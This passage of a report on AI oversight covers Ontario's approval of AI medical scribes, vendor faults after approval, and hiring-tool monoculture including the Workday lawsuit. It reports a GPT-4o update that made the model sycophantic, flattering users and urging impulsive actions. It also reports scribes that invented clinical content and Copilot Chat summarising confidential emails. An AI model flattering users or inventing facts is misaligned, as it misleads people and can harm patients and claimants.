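| Privacy and legal controls, other than bias | 120 | 23% | 83 |
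| Security controls and assessments | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Note formats and transcription features | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |

None of these criteria had a minimum score. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy would have needed 73% of the remaining points to pass, instead of 70% of the total. The average approved vendor would have passed with 22 points to spare even if its notes had earned no points. But a vendor with no presence in Ontario would have needed full marks for everything else, including its notes, to reach the pass mark of 371.

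These scores measured how attractive a vendor was as a supplier much more than how well its product wrote notes. A province may still reasonably want to support local companies, and a vendor with local staff may give clinics better help.

### Two simulated consultations

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Each vendor ran the recordings through its system and returned the notes with a signed statement that it had not edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

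The notes from all 20 approved vendors had problems. Nine systems invented content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Some notes included "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed this. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of their two notes, and six of those missed them in both.

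Two recordings can show that such errors happen, but not how often. A system that invented something in half of its notes would have a one in four chance of producing two notes without any inventions. The 11 vendors whose notes contained none may therefore not be much safer than the other nine. The results also do not mean that 60% of real notes name the wrong drug, since all 12 systems could have failed on the same difficult drug name in one recording.

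The vendors did not have to demonstrate their products live. The Auditor General pointed out that vendors could have run the recordings several times or altered the notes before submitting them, which would have made their products look better in the test than they really were.

The test also dates from before the list opened in April 2025. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) summarises a June 2026 meeting where participants said that scribes were changing rapidly and needed regular evaluation. Today's versions may well make fewer mistakes, but a clinic that counts on this is relying on a version that Supply Ontario's evaluators did not test.

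### What a clinic could infer from "approved"

Two Ontario family doctors who use scribes, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, describe in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* what the province told doctors. Approved scribes, it assured them, met "provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage". A doctor could easily have taken this to mean that experts had tested each product and found it good enough to use. The checks were weaker than that:

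| What a clinic might assume | What the evaluators had |
|---|---|
| The notes are accurate | The vendor's declaration and notes from two recordings, with no minimum score |
| An outside auditor has checked the vendor's security | Audit reports or certificates from nine of the 20 vendors, and declarations from the rest |
| Patients' data stays in Canada | The vendor's confirmation, without supporting evidence |
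| The scribe copes with different accents | A description of how the vendor controls bias, without test results |

The second assumption would be especially easy to make, because Supply Ontario states on its page for buyers that vendors had to provide at least one recognised security certification. The Auditor General found that 11 of the 20 vendors had submitted none. The bidding rules let vendors give a date by which they could provide their security documents instead.

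No central body had tested Epic's tool for all the hospitals, so a careful hospital had a reason to do its own test. Ontario's list could have removed that reason. A small practice that saw "approved" might sensibly have spent its time training staff instead of repeating a test it thought the province had done properly.

Supply Ontario and its partners knew more than the clinics did because they had every vendor's notes on the same consultations, along with the evaluators' comments. The page for buyers explains the selection criteria but does not mention the errors in the notes. The Auditor General made those errors public in May 2026, more than a year after clinics could start buying from the list. With even a short table of each product's mistakes, a clinic would have known what to look for when checking its notes.

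### Supply Ontario's replies

Supply Ontario rejected the Auditor General's recommendation to give security, privacy, bias and accuracy more weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave them enough. The 4% figure does understate how much attention accuracy received, because the first stage also covered the quality of notes, but at that stage vendors only had to declare that they met the requirements.

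The agency agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases, though its reply mentions security and privacy but not accuracy. It will also require vendors to submit the results of bias tests and will consider live demonstrations. For future scribe purchases, it will look into whether the software could require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note. OntarioMD already advises doctors to review the notes, but the Auditor General found that the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

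Most of these promises concern future purchases, while the current list runs until April 2028. But Supply Ontario said that all current scribe contracts now include an annual independent audit report on security. Like the audit in OpenAI's government contract, such a report would not show whether notes contained the wrong drug.

### After the purchase

It is unclear whether anyone collects errors in notes from clinics across Ontario. Neither the Auditor General's report nor Supply Ontario's page for buyers names a body that does. The scoring considered whether vendors monitored and improved the accuracy of their own notes, but even a vendor that does this well could find faults only in its own product. According to a participant at the C.D. Howe meeting, scribes generally fall outside Health Canada's rules for medical devices, so clinics may not be able to rely on device reporting either.

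A doctor who spots the wrong drug in an AI scribe's draft can correct it, complain to the vendor or switch to another scribe, but the next clinic to buy the product may never hear about the error.

A shared record could reveal errors that individual clinicians would rarely see. Through a national programme, Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded body that promotes digital health, offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a funded scribe licence for a year. By June 2026 they had used scribes in more than 11.5 million patient encounters, averaging about 1.2 million a month, or roughly 120 for each clinician. If one note in 10,000 contained a particular dangerous error, a clinician would see it about once in seven years, but it would occur about 120 times a month across the programme.

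The programme improved on Ontario's process by including live demonstrations when it tested vendors. An independent evaluation found that about 90% of clinicians considered the scribes valuable and about three-quarters reported saving time. These benefits are substantial, but user satisfaction does not measure accuracy, because a doctor who overlooks an omission has no reason to be dissatisfied.

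Most provinces and territories in the programme let clinicians choose any approved vendor, while Nova Scotia chose one for the whole province. Having one vendor could make a fault easier to trace, but the fault would also reach every clinician in Nova Scotia's programme. Using several vendors offers some protection against such a widespread fault only if their products do not fail in the same way.

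It is also unclear whether the brands on Ontario's list share underlying models. The Auditor General did not examine this, and the main criteria on Supply Ontario's page do not include naming the model or its version. Several small companies could have built their scribes on the same speech recognition system or large language model. If they did, a clinic that switched brands after an error might get the same error from the new one, and a fault in one model might appear in the records as unrelated complaints about several products.

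Supply Ontario could use the notes it already has to look for signs that the vendors' systems share a model. Every vendor worked from the same recordings, so it could check whether the 12 systems that recorded the wrong drug all wrote the same wrong name. A match would not prove that they shared a model, since an unclear recording could cause different systems to make the same error. But it would give Supply Ontario a good reason to ask those vendors which models their products use.

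## Faults that vendors introduced after approval

In four incidents between April 2025 and April 2026, users usually noticed faults in general-purpose models before the vendors' own tests detected them, even though a vendor serves thousands of customers and seems well placed to notice a fault they share. The vendors could trace causes that no customer could have traced, and repair them for everyone.

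### A more flattering ChatGPT

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One introduced a new training score that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Training makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score well. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

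Before the release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's tests of its skills and behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

Users liked the faulty version, so a department that judged the model by staff satisfaction might have recorded an improvement. If a social worker asks whether an assessment is sound, for example, a sycophantic model is more likely to agree that it is, and the social worker is more likely to be pleased with the model.

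### Three faults in Claude's servers

Claude runs on three kinds of chip and reaches customers through several services. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that entered this machinery in August 2025:

- From August 5, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for a coming feature that would let it take in much longer texts.
- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code.
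- At about the same time, new software for choosing the next word exposed an older fault. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a shortcut for finding the likeliest ones sometimes dropped the likeliest of all.

On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected by the first fault from 0.8% to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Complaints also jumped on August 29. Anthropic had both the complaints and a record of the change, but it had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems and took days to link the two.

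InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the complaints as "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Sorting them by symptom could have grouped two faults together, because both made answers vaguely worse, or separated reports of the same fault, because it looked different on different platforms. Sorting by model, server and time would have worked better, but users do not know which server has answered them.

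Users could not easily confirm a fault by comparing their experiences. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server, and their next messages tended to go there too, so one programmer could have repeated problems while a colleague had none. Repeating a request was not a reliable check either, because the word-choosing fault could affect one request but not an identical one.

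Customers' exposure also depended on which service they used to reach the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect either platform. Even if the peak rate had lasted all month, a clinic making 2,000 requests a month through Bedrock would have had about four misrouted. To be useful, pooled reports would need to name the service as well as the model, because customers using the same model faced very different risks.

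Anthropic's tests were not sensitive enough to pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, because a test on a correctly configured server cannot show that other requests are going to the wrong one. A workaround for a related problem had also hidden the word-choosing fault since December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault then came and went, depending on things like whether debugging tools were on.

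Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback. In the postmortem, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic acknowledges that this keeps engineers from examining the conversations they need to reproduce a fault. A complaint on social media that "Claude got worse this week" is little help to them unless the user also sends the conversation.

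### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software with Claude. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the product, none of which altered the underlying models.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long waits could make the program look frozen. On March 26, it tried to save users money by clearing Claude's old reasoning when they returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program clear it on every later turn too, so Claude continued with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

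Software that called Claude directly through Anthropic's programming interface was unaffected. Two offices using Opus 4.6 on the same day could therefore have received work of different quality if one used Claude Code and the other used its own tool built on that interface. An approval record that listed only "Opus 4.6" would have shown no change in either office.

The memory bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers have.

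Weeks of testing had found no sign of harm from the word limit. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop. Because the three changes reached different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had begun investigating in early March but could not at first tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

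### Confidential emails in Copilot Chat

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which VA's clinicians also use, can draw on a user's emails. An organisation can label an email as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy meant to stop Copilot from processing it. In early 2026, Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such a policy.

Customers first reported the problem on January 21, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft issued an alert on February 3. The Stack, a technology news site, saw a log of alerts showing that Microsoft had found the error in its code and begun a repair within three hours of logging the fault. The complaint had apparently taken 13 days to reach the people who could diagnose it.

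The public record does not show when the defect arose or how many organisations it affected (TechInformed, 2026). The defect may therefore have been present from the start rather than introduced after customers had approved the product. The rule was fairly new, as Microsoft had told administrators to expect its general release in August 2025.

A confidentiality control had failed, but Microsoft's first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which an administrator could easily have read as a complaint about poor summaries. The Stack suggests that this mild wording is partly why the alert went largely unnoticed until a news site reported it two weeks later.

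McMahon reported in *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot* (BBC News) that the notice also appeared on a support site for NHS staff in England, and that part of it implied the NHS was affected. The NHS replied that the contents of any processed emails would have stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had been exposed. Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. That limits the likely harm, although a user could still have pasted an unlabelled summary into a document for someone else. Local staff could see the notice on the support site, but Microsoft's wording was no clearer there.

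### How long the faults lasted

The repair date is the latest date a vendor could have detected a fault, so several of the times below are upper limits.

| Fault | Users it reached | First sign, and who found it | Time to detection | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: flattery | ChatGPT users | User feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring | 3 days | New system prompt that night, then a return to the old version |
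| Claude: wrong servers | Some Sonnet 4 users | User complaints, which jumped after 24 days | Up to 30 days | Corrected routing |
| Claude: stray characters | Some users of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | User complaints | 8 days | Return to the old setting |
| Claude: lost words | Some Haiku 3.5 users, and probably some using Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | User complaints | Up to 10 days for Haiku 3.5 | Return to the old software, then an exact method in place of the shortcut |
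| Claude Code: less reasoning | Users who kept the default | User complaints soon after the change | Up to 34 days | Higher default |
| Claude Code: lost memory | Users returning to idle sessions | User complaints of forgetfulness | Up to 15 days | Corrected software |
| Claude Code: word limit | Claude Code users | Anthropic's broader tests, during an investigation that complaints had prompted | Up to 4 days | Instruction removed |
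| Copilot Chat: labelled emails | Organisations relying on the rule | Customer reports | Unknown, then 13 days from first report to alert | Corrected software |

Most of the people who caught Claude's faults were probably programmers, who are unusually good at it because they run the code and see it fail. By late August 2025, developers were posting examples of failures on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. A claimant who receives a letter with the wrong deadline has no similar test, so a fault of the same size could last much longer in a benefits office.

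### What a vendor may read, keep and analyse

A vendor can look for faults only in data that its contracts let it use. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* treats a business customer as the controller of personal data in the customer's prompts, and Anthropic as the processor. In data protection law, the controller decides what the data is for, and the processor handles it on the controller's behalf. A hospital's agreement with Anthropic therefore mainly determines how Anthropic may use the hospital's prompts.

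Such an agreement has to specify whether the vendor's staff can read conversations, how long the vendor can keep them, and whether it can use software to look for patterns in them. A contract can grant these permissions separately. For example, it could let the vendor store prompts for a month to detect abuse but let its staff read only those that users submit as feedback.

Under zero data retention, the vendor keeps neither the request nor the answer after returning the answer, usually with some exceptions set out in the contract. If the terms allow, it can still record the time, the model version and the server. From these records, a vendor could find that 0.18% of requests had gone to the wrong server, but it could not tell which answers were wrong because it would no longer have the text to check.

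The customer can keep its own records instead. Sherwood Forest Hospitals, an NHS trust, tells staff in its acceptable use policy that Copilot stores their interactions. The information Copilot uses stays in the NHS's shared part of Microsoft's cloud and is not shared with Microsoft. This kind of arrangement protects patients while leaving a record that the health service might be able to search. If a hospital suspected a fault, it could send the vendor a few examples with patients' details removed.

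### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study usage without having staff read raw conversations. It works as follows:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted done, while leaving out private details.
2. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together.
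3. The system discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a further check removes any group whose summary contains private information.
5. The system arranges the groups from broad to specific so that analysts can browse them.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics. It reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. On real traffic, it helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, a pattern that was not visible in any single conversation. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, analyzing the 200 invented clinics' 400,000 monthly uses would cost less than $200 a month if their conversations were of similar length.

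Clio would probably still miss the county's forty wrong appeal letters. If it grouped conversations by task, those letters would be grouped with thousands of correct ones. A question about whether users had corrected a date might pick them out, but only if the officers had typed their corrections into the chat. Even then, a group of forty could be too small to keep. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might be extracted from Clio's summaries, gives a group of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one that Clio would remove.

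The published studies also leave out business customers, who matter most here. Tamkin and colleagues excluded them, and so did the pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), which used the same system under its new name, Anthropic Insights. In the pilot, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. They received only the summaries but were free to publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. So a vendor can let outsiders study its usage data without handing over the conversations, although Anthropic found that the process was slow and took a lot of staff time.

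Such summaries can also mislead. When the system puts a conversation in the wrong category, the mistake is hard to catch because nobody can read the original. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one even in those that went well. Anyone using the method to count failures would need to include "no problem" as an answer and test the question on conversations that people could check.

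Outside privacy testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's summaries and failed. However, they linked one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. This would protect users better but hide more rare failures.

### What the vendor gains and lacks

A vendor that finds a fault can compare versions, see which servers handled which requests, and repair the service for everyone at once, none of which a hospital or purchaser can do. To withdraw a flattering version of ChatGPT, OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous model. If each of the 500 million weekly users had needed to install a repair, many would have kept the flattering version for weeks.

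A vendor rarely learns what happened after its model answered a user. OpenAI or Anthropic, for example, is unlikely to hear whether a claimant missed an appeal deadline or a patient took the wrong tablets. Unless users report such outcomes, the vendor's records may show only a normal-looking exchange and no complaint.

Vendors also have commercial reasons not to disclose faults. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies face competitive pressure to withhold usage data, even when releasing it would serve the public, because it could reveal who their users are. News of a fault could also drive customers to a rival. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

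Anthropic and OpenAI published unusually frank accounts of their mistakes, and customers learned a good deal from them. But by then, users had already complained publicly about the drop in Claude's quality. These incidents are therefore better evidence of how vendors explain known faults than of whether they disclose faults that nobody outside the company has noticed.

### Version pinning and change notices

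A customer pins a version by asking for one exact release of a model instead of whichever release the vendor currently supplies under a general name. Pinning gives a department time to test a new release before switching to it. It usually only postpones the change, because vendors retire old releases. It also covers just the model, and most of the eight faults lay elsewhere:

| Incident | Would pinning the model have helped? | What could a notice have offered? |
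|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes, where a service allowed it | A date from which to watch for changes, though OpenAI did not yet know about the flattery |
| Claude's server faults | No, because the faults lay in the servers | Dates and models affected, so that customers could recheck their work |
| Claude Code changes | No, because the models stayed the same | Warning of new settings and instructions |
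| Copilot Chat fault | No, because the error lay in how Copilot handled labelled emails | A plain statement that a confidentiality rule had failed |

A customer could also freeze the surrounding product, where the vendor allows it, but may then miss fixes. Anthropic fixed the memory bug in a new version of Claude Code, so an office that had frozen a faulty version would have kept the bug.

A notice is most useful when it lets a department find the work it needs to recheck. Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) listed two of the server faults on September 9, 2025, with their dates and the models affected. A benefits office that kept dated logs could have found the letters it wrote with those models on those dates. It would still have had to read them all, because it could not tell from the notice which ones the faults had affected.

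Notices also have to reach someone who will act on them. Anthropic explained the lower reasoning setting in messages inside Claude Code and later made the setting easier to change, but most users kept the default. Those messages went to the person using the tool, who may not have known that someone had approved it under different settings. In the county, OpenAI's emails about reduced functionality would go to the purchasing office rather than to the people using the service. That office would need a list of the departments using the service, and each department would need someone responsible for deciding whether to test it again.

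Some changes will arrive without notice, so a department also needs to repeat its own tests regularly. After the repair for the Copilot fault had arrived, the administrator at Office 365 IT Pros wrote a confidential email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot refused to disclose the contents. The same one-email test would probably have exposed the fault before the repair. The administrator's organisation had been affected, but the administrator learned of this only from a reader's comment.

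Small losses of quality are much harder to detect. Suppose a model answers 90% of test cases correctly, and an update lowers this to 87%. With separate random samples, a department would need about 1,800 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both versions on the same cases can greatly reduce this number. Few departments have hundreds of cases with reliable answers, but a central purchaser could assemble them from several departments and run them whenever the vendor announced a change.

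## Hiring: one screening vendor, many employers

An employer that tests its screening software can learn how often the software rejects suitable applicants, but not whether other employers reject the same people. If many employers use the same tool, an applicant it misjudges could be denied an interview by all of them, while each employer's records show only one rejection.

### Rejected by both employers

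Suppose 1,000 people apply to two employers, and all of them are suitable for both jobs. Each employer wrongly rejects 100 of them, or 10%. If the errors are independent, we would expect both employers to reject the same ten people (10% of 10%, or 1%). If both instead reject the same 80 people, that is eight times the expected number.

| Suitable applicants | If errors are independent | If errors mostly coincide |
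|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected by each employer | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongly rejected by both | 10 | 80 |
| Wrongly rejected by only one | 180 | 40 |
| Wrongly rejected by neither | 810 | 880 |

An audit at either employer would find a 10% error rate in both columns. When the errors coincide, more people avoid them entirely, but eight times as many people get no interview from either employer.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduced this ratio to measure outcome homogenisation, the tendency of the same people to get a bad result from every decision-maker. The ratio is the share of people whom every decision-maker fails, divided by the product of the decision-makers' separate failure rates. If errors are independent, the ratio is 1. Like the variance formula for the 200 benefits offices, the ratio depends on how errors coincide.

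Interpreting a ratio requires knowing the failure rates and the number of employers. In the example it cannot exceed 10, because at most 10% of applicants can be rejected by both employers. With three employers it could reach 100. A ratio of 8 therefore means that errors overlap almost completely with two employers, but much less with three.

A high ratio also does not prove that a shared tool caused it, since two recruiters working separately might both misread an unusual career history. To test the effect of sharing, Bommasani and colleagues trained groups of simple models on US census data to predict things such as employment and health insurance. In some groups, all the models were trained on the same people's records, while in others each model was trained on different records. Sharing records generally raised the ratio, although the models' error rates were nearly identical either way.

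The results were mixed when the systems shared a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. In tests on photographs, systems built on a shared model failed the same people less often than systems trained from scratch. In tests on text, which all used a shared model, the ratio was highest when developers left that model unchanged and trained only a small final layer for each task. The models were small by today's standards, but the photograph result is a good reason to measure how much failures overlap instead of assuming it.

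In the census tests, the ratio was higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. An audit that compared only racial groups could therefore miss people whom every system failed.

### A more accurate tool can lead to worse hires

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture." In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically that it can harm employers too, even when the shared tool is more accurate than their own recruiters and never suddenly fails.

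In their main model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate is equally valuable to both employers, but neither can observe that value directly. Each employer can rank the candidates using its own recruiters or a tool from an outside vendor. The two sets of recruiters are equally accurate and make independent errors. The tool gives both employers the same ranking. The employers hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept any offer.

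The result depends on two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is better, on average, than the second name on that list.
- The employer that hires second does better if the first employer used a less accurate ranking, because that leaves better candidates in the pool.

If both conditions hold, then however accurate the recruiters are, there is some tool more accurate than they are that each employer would choose regardless of what the other did. Yet both employers would make better hires on average if neither used that tool.

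An employer that hires first gains from the tool's accuracy. If it hires second and its rival has used the same tool, it gets the second name on the same list, mistakes included, and loses the independent judgment its own recruiters could have offered. At a certain level of accuracy, the gain and the loss cancel out. A slightly more accurate tool is then worth using, but the rival also has it and is more likely to take the best candidate first. This harm outweighs the small gain from using the tool.

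The loss from sharing a tool can be small. In one example with three candidates, the total value of the hires was about 4% lower with the shared tool. In another, with three employers and four candidates, each employer's average result fell only from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The effect disappears if the tool is much more accurate than the recruiters, because its accuracy makes up for the lost independence. It also depends on the pattern of errors in the rankings. Under one standard model, Plackett-Luce, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With 15 candidates and another pattern of errors, the second employer did better using the same ranking as its rival than using an equally accurate independent one. Real employers also want different things from a candidate, which the model leaves out.

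A later theoretical paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), bounds the losses in a hiring market where employers receive advice, and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". It leaves other models of monoculture for future work. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, "welfare" means the total quality of the people hired, so it could be high even if employers rejected the same suitable applicants every time.

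### How often language models err alike

Employers that use different language models might hope that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested this with answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and with ratings of résumés:

| Test | Models | Items | How alike the errors were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 questions | When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses |
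| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 questions | 42%, against 13% for random guesses |
| Résumé ratings | 20, from five companies | 1,800 pairings of 60 résumés with 30 jobs | Correlation of about 0.65 between two models of average accuracy from different companies |

Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. For the résumés, an "error" was the difference between a model's rating and a person's. If that person judged a résumé oddly, every model would appear to err in the same direction, so the 0.65 figure is probably somewhat too high.

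Even so, models from different companies can make very similar errors. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though there is no publicly stated link between them. An employer that chose Writer's model to avoid relying on Google's would have gained almost no independence on those questions. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors. The newest models in the résumé test dated from late 2024, so today's could be even more alike, but only a new test could confirm that.

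The researchers then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When the employers used 20 different language models, about 20% received none. If they had all used one model, the same quarter of applicants would have received every interview and the other 75% none. These figures include some people who were presumably unsuitable, so they aren't error rates.

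Another test suggests that most errors are less widely shared. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) changed the qualifications on résumés to see whether models noticed. About 13% of the errors were shared by more than half of the models. That is a stricter standard than agreement between two models, so the results do not conflict. The models did worse on real, anonymised résumés from Reddit than in the main test, so the main results probably overstate their performance.

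### The case for sharing a tool

Human recruiters also share biases, and they may agree for good reasons, such as wanting the same skills, so replacing one shared tool with hundreds of recruiters would not make their errors independent. But human bias varies between employers. Bommasani and colleagues cite research by Patrick Kline and others that traced 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions to 21% of firms. An applicant whom one of those firms treats unfairly has a better chance elsewhere, unless the other firms use a tool with the same bias.

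A shared tool may also help some applicants. In a second simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 30 employers each had one job to fill from 60 applicants. The number of jobs was fixed, so if the shared model overlooked one person, somebody else was hired. Applicants who got offers received more of them and could choose an employer they liked better. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications, which would help people with little time to apply. Someone who applied to 30 employers was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

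When every employer used the same model, employers did less well because the best applicants were less likely to be hired. Employers did best with the latest model from each of several companies, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random. Choosing more varied models can therefore leave employers worse off if those models are weaker.

The vendor of a shared tool could correct a fault once for every employer, much as OpenAI fixed a fault for all its users when it withdrew its flattering update. But millions of OpenAI's users could see the flattery, whereas an employer rarely learns that someone it rejected would have done the job well. A screening fault could therefore last for years without a complaint that anyone could check.

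### What the courts have decided about Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is a US lawsuit about screening software that many employers share. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and alleges that he was rejected for all of them. He and other applicants allege that Workday's AI discriminates by race, age, disability and sex. Workday denies the claims in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

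According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the case now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two companies built the features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. A fault in one would not necessarily affect the others. Because the tools are not simply a general-purpose model, the case is more useful as a test of who is responsible for a shared tool than as evidence about language models.

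A run of rejections is weak evidence of bias. If every application had an independent 2% chance of success, about 13% of people who sent 100 applications would be rejected every time, even without discrimination. The applicants need to show a disparate impact, meaning that the tools put a protected group at a significant disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it, and no court has found that the tools did so.

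| Question | What the applicants allege | What Workday replies | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the tools influence who is rejected? | They recommend some applicants and reject others | Employers make the decisions | The allegation is plausible enough to proceed |
| Do they disadvantage older applicants? | Yes | There is no evidence of it | Nothing yet |
| Can a vendor be liable for discrimination? | Yes, because it performs hiring work for employers | It only supplies software | Yes, if employers delegated hiring functions to its tools |
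| Can thousands of applicants sue over age together? | Yes, because they all faced the same system | No, because every employer and job is different | Yes for now, with a hearing due in March 2027 |

The court first addressed the vendor's responsibility in 2024, when it rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that Workday could plausibly be an agent of its customers, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that Workday would not be liable as an agent if its software merely applied an employer's own criteria, as a spreadsheet does when someone sorts it by age. Workday could be liable if its tools took part in the decision by recommending some applicants over others.

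The May 16, 2025 order allowed people aged 40 or over to be notified of the age claim and join it if they had applied for jobs since September 24, 2020 and Workday's AI had denied them a recommendation. Judge Rita Lin held that the AI system was a "unified policy" that could be judged for all of them together, even if its effects varied between employers. The ruling was preliminary and required little evidence, and Workday could challenge it later.

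In March 2026 Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants, as HR Dive reported. In July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal the decision to allow such claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

A ruling on June 22, 2026 went further on the vendor's own responsibility. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that under California law a vendor in Workday's position is directly liable for its own part in an employer's hiring, whether or not the employer is also liable. This liability covers California-based conduct even if the applicant lives elsewhere. The court decided only whether the applicants had made a valid claim, and they have yet to prove that Workday did what they allege.

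On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to allow wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday argued that for most of these people, there was no evidence that its AI had scored them. It also said that the applicants' statements described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

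The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection are likely to report rejections of both kinds. A fair test would compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants, with and without the tools. But the figures do show that many rejections through Workday's platform probably had nothing to do with its AI. Workday stated that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period at issue, and that total probably includes many such rejections.

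Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### Who could assemble the evidence

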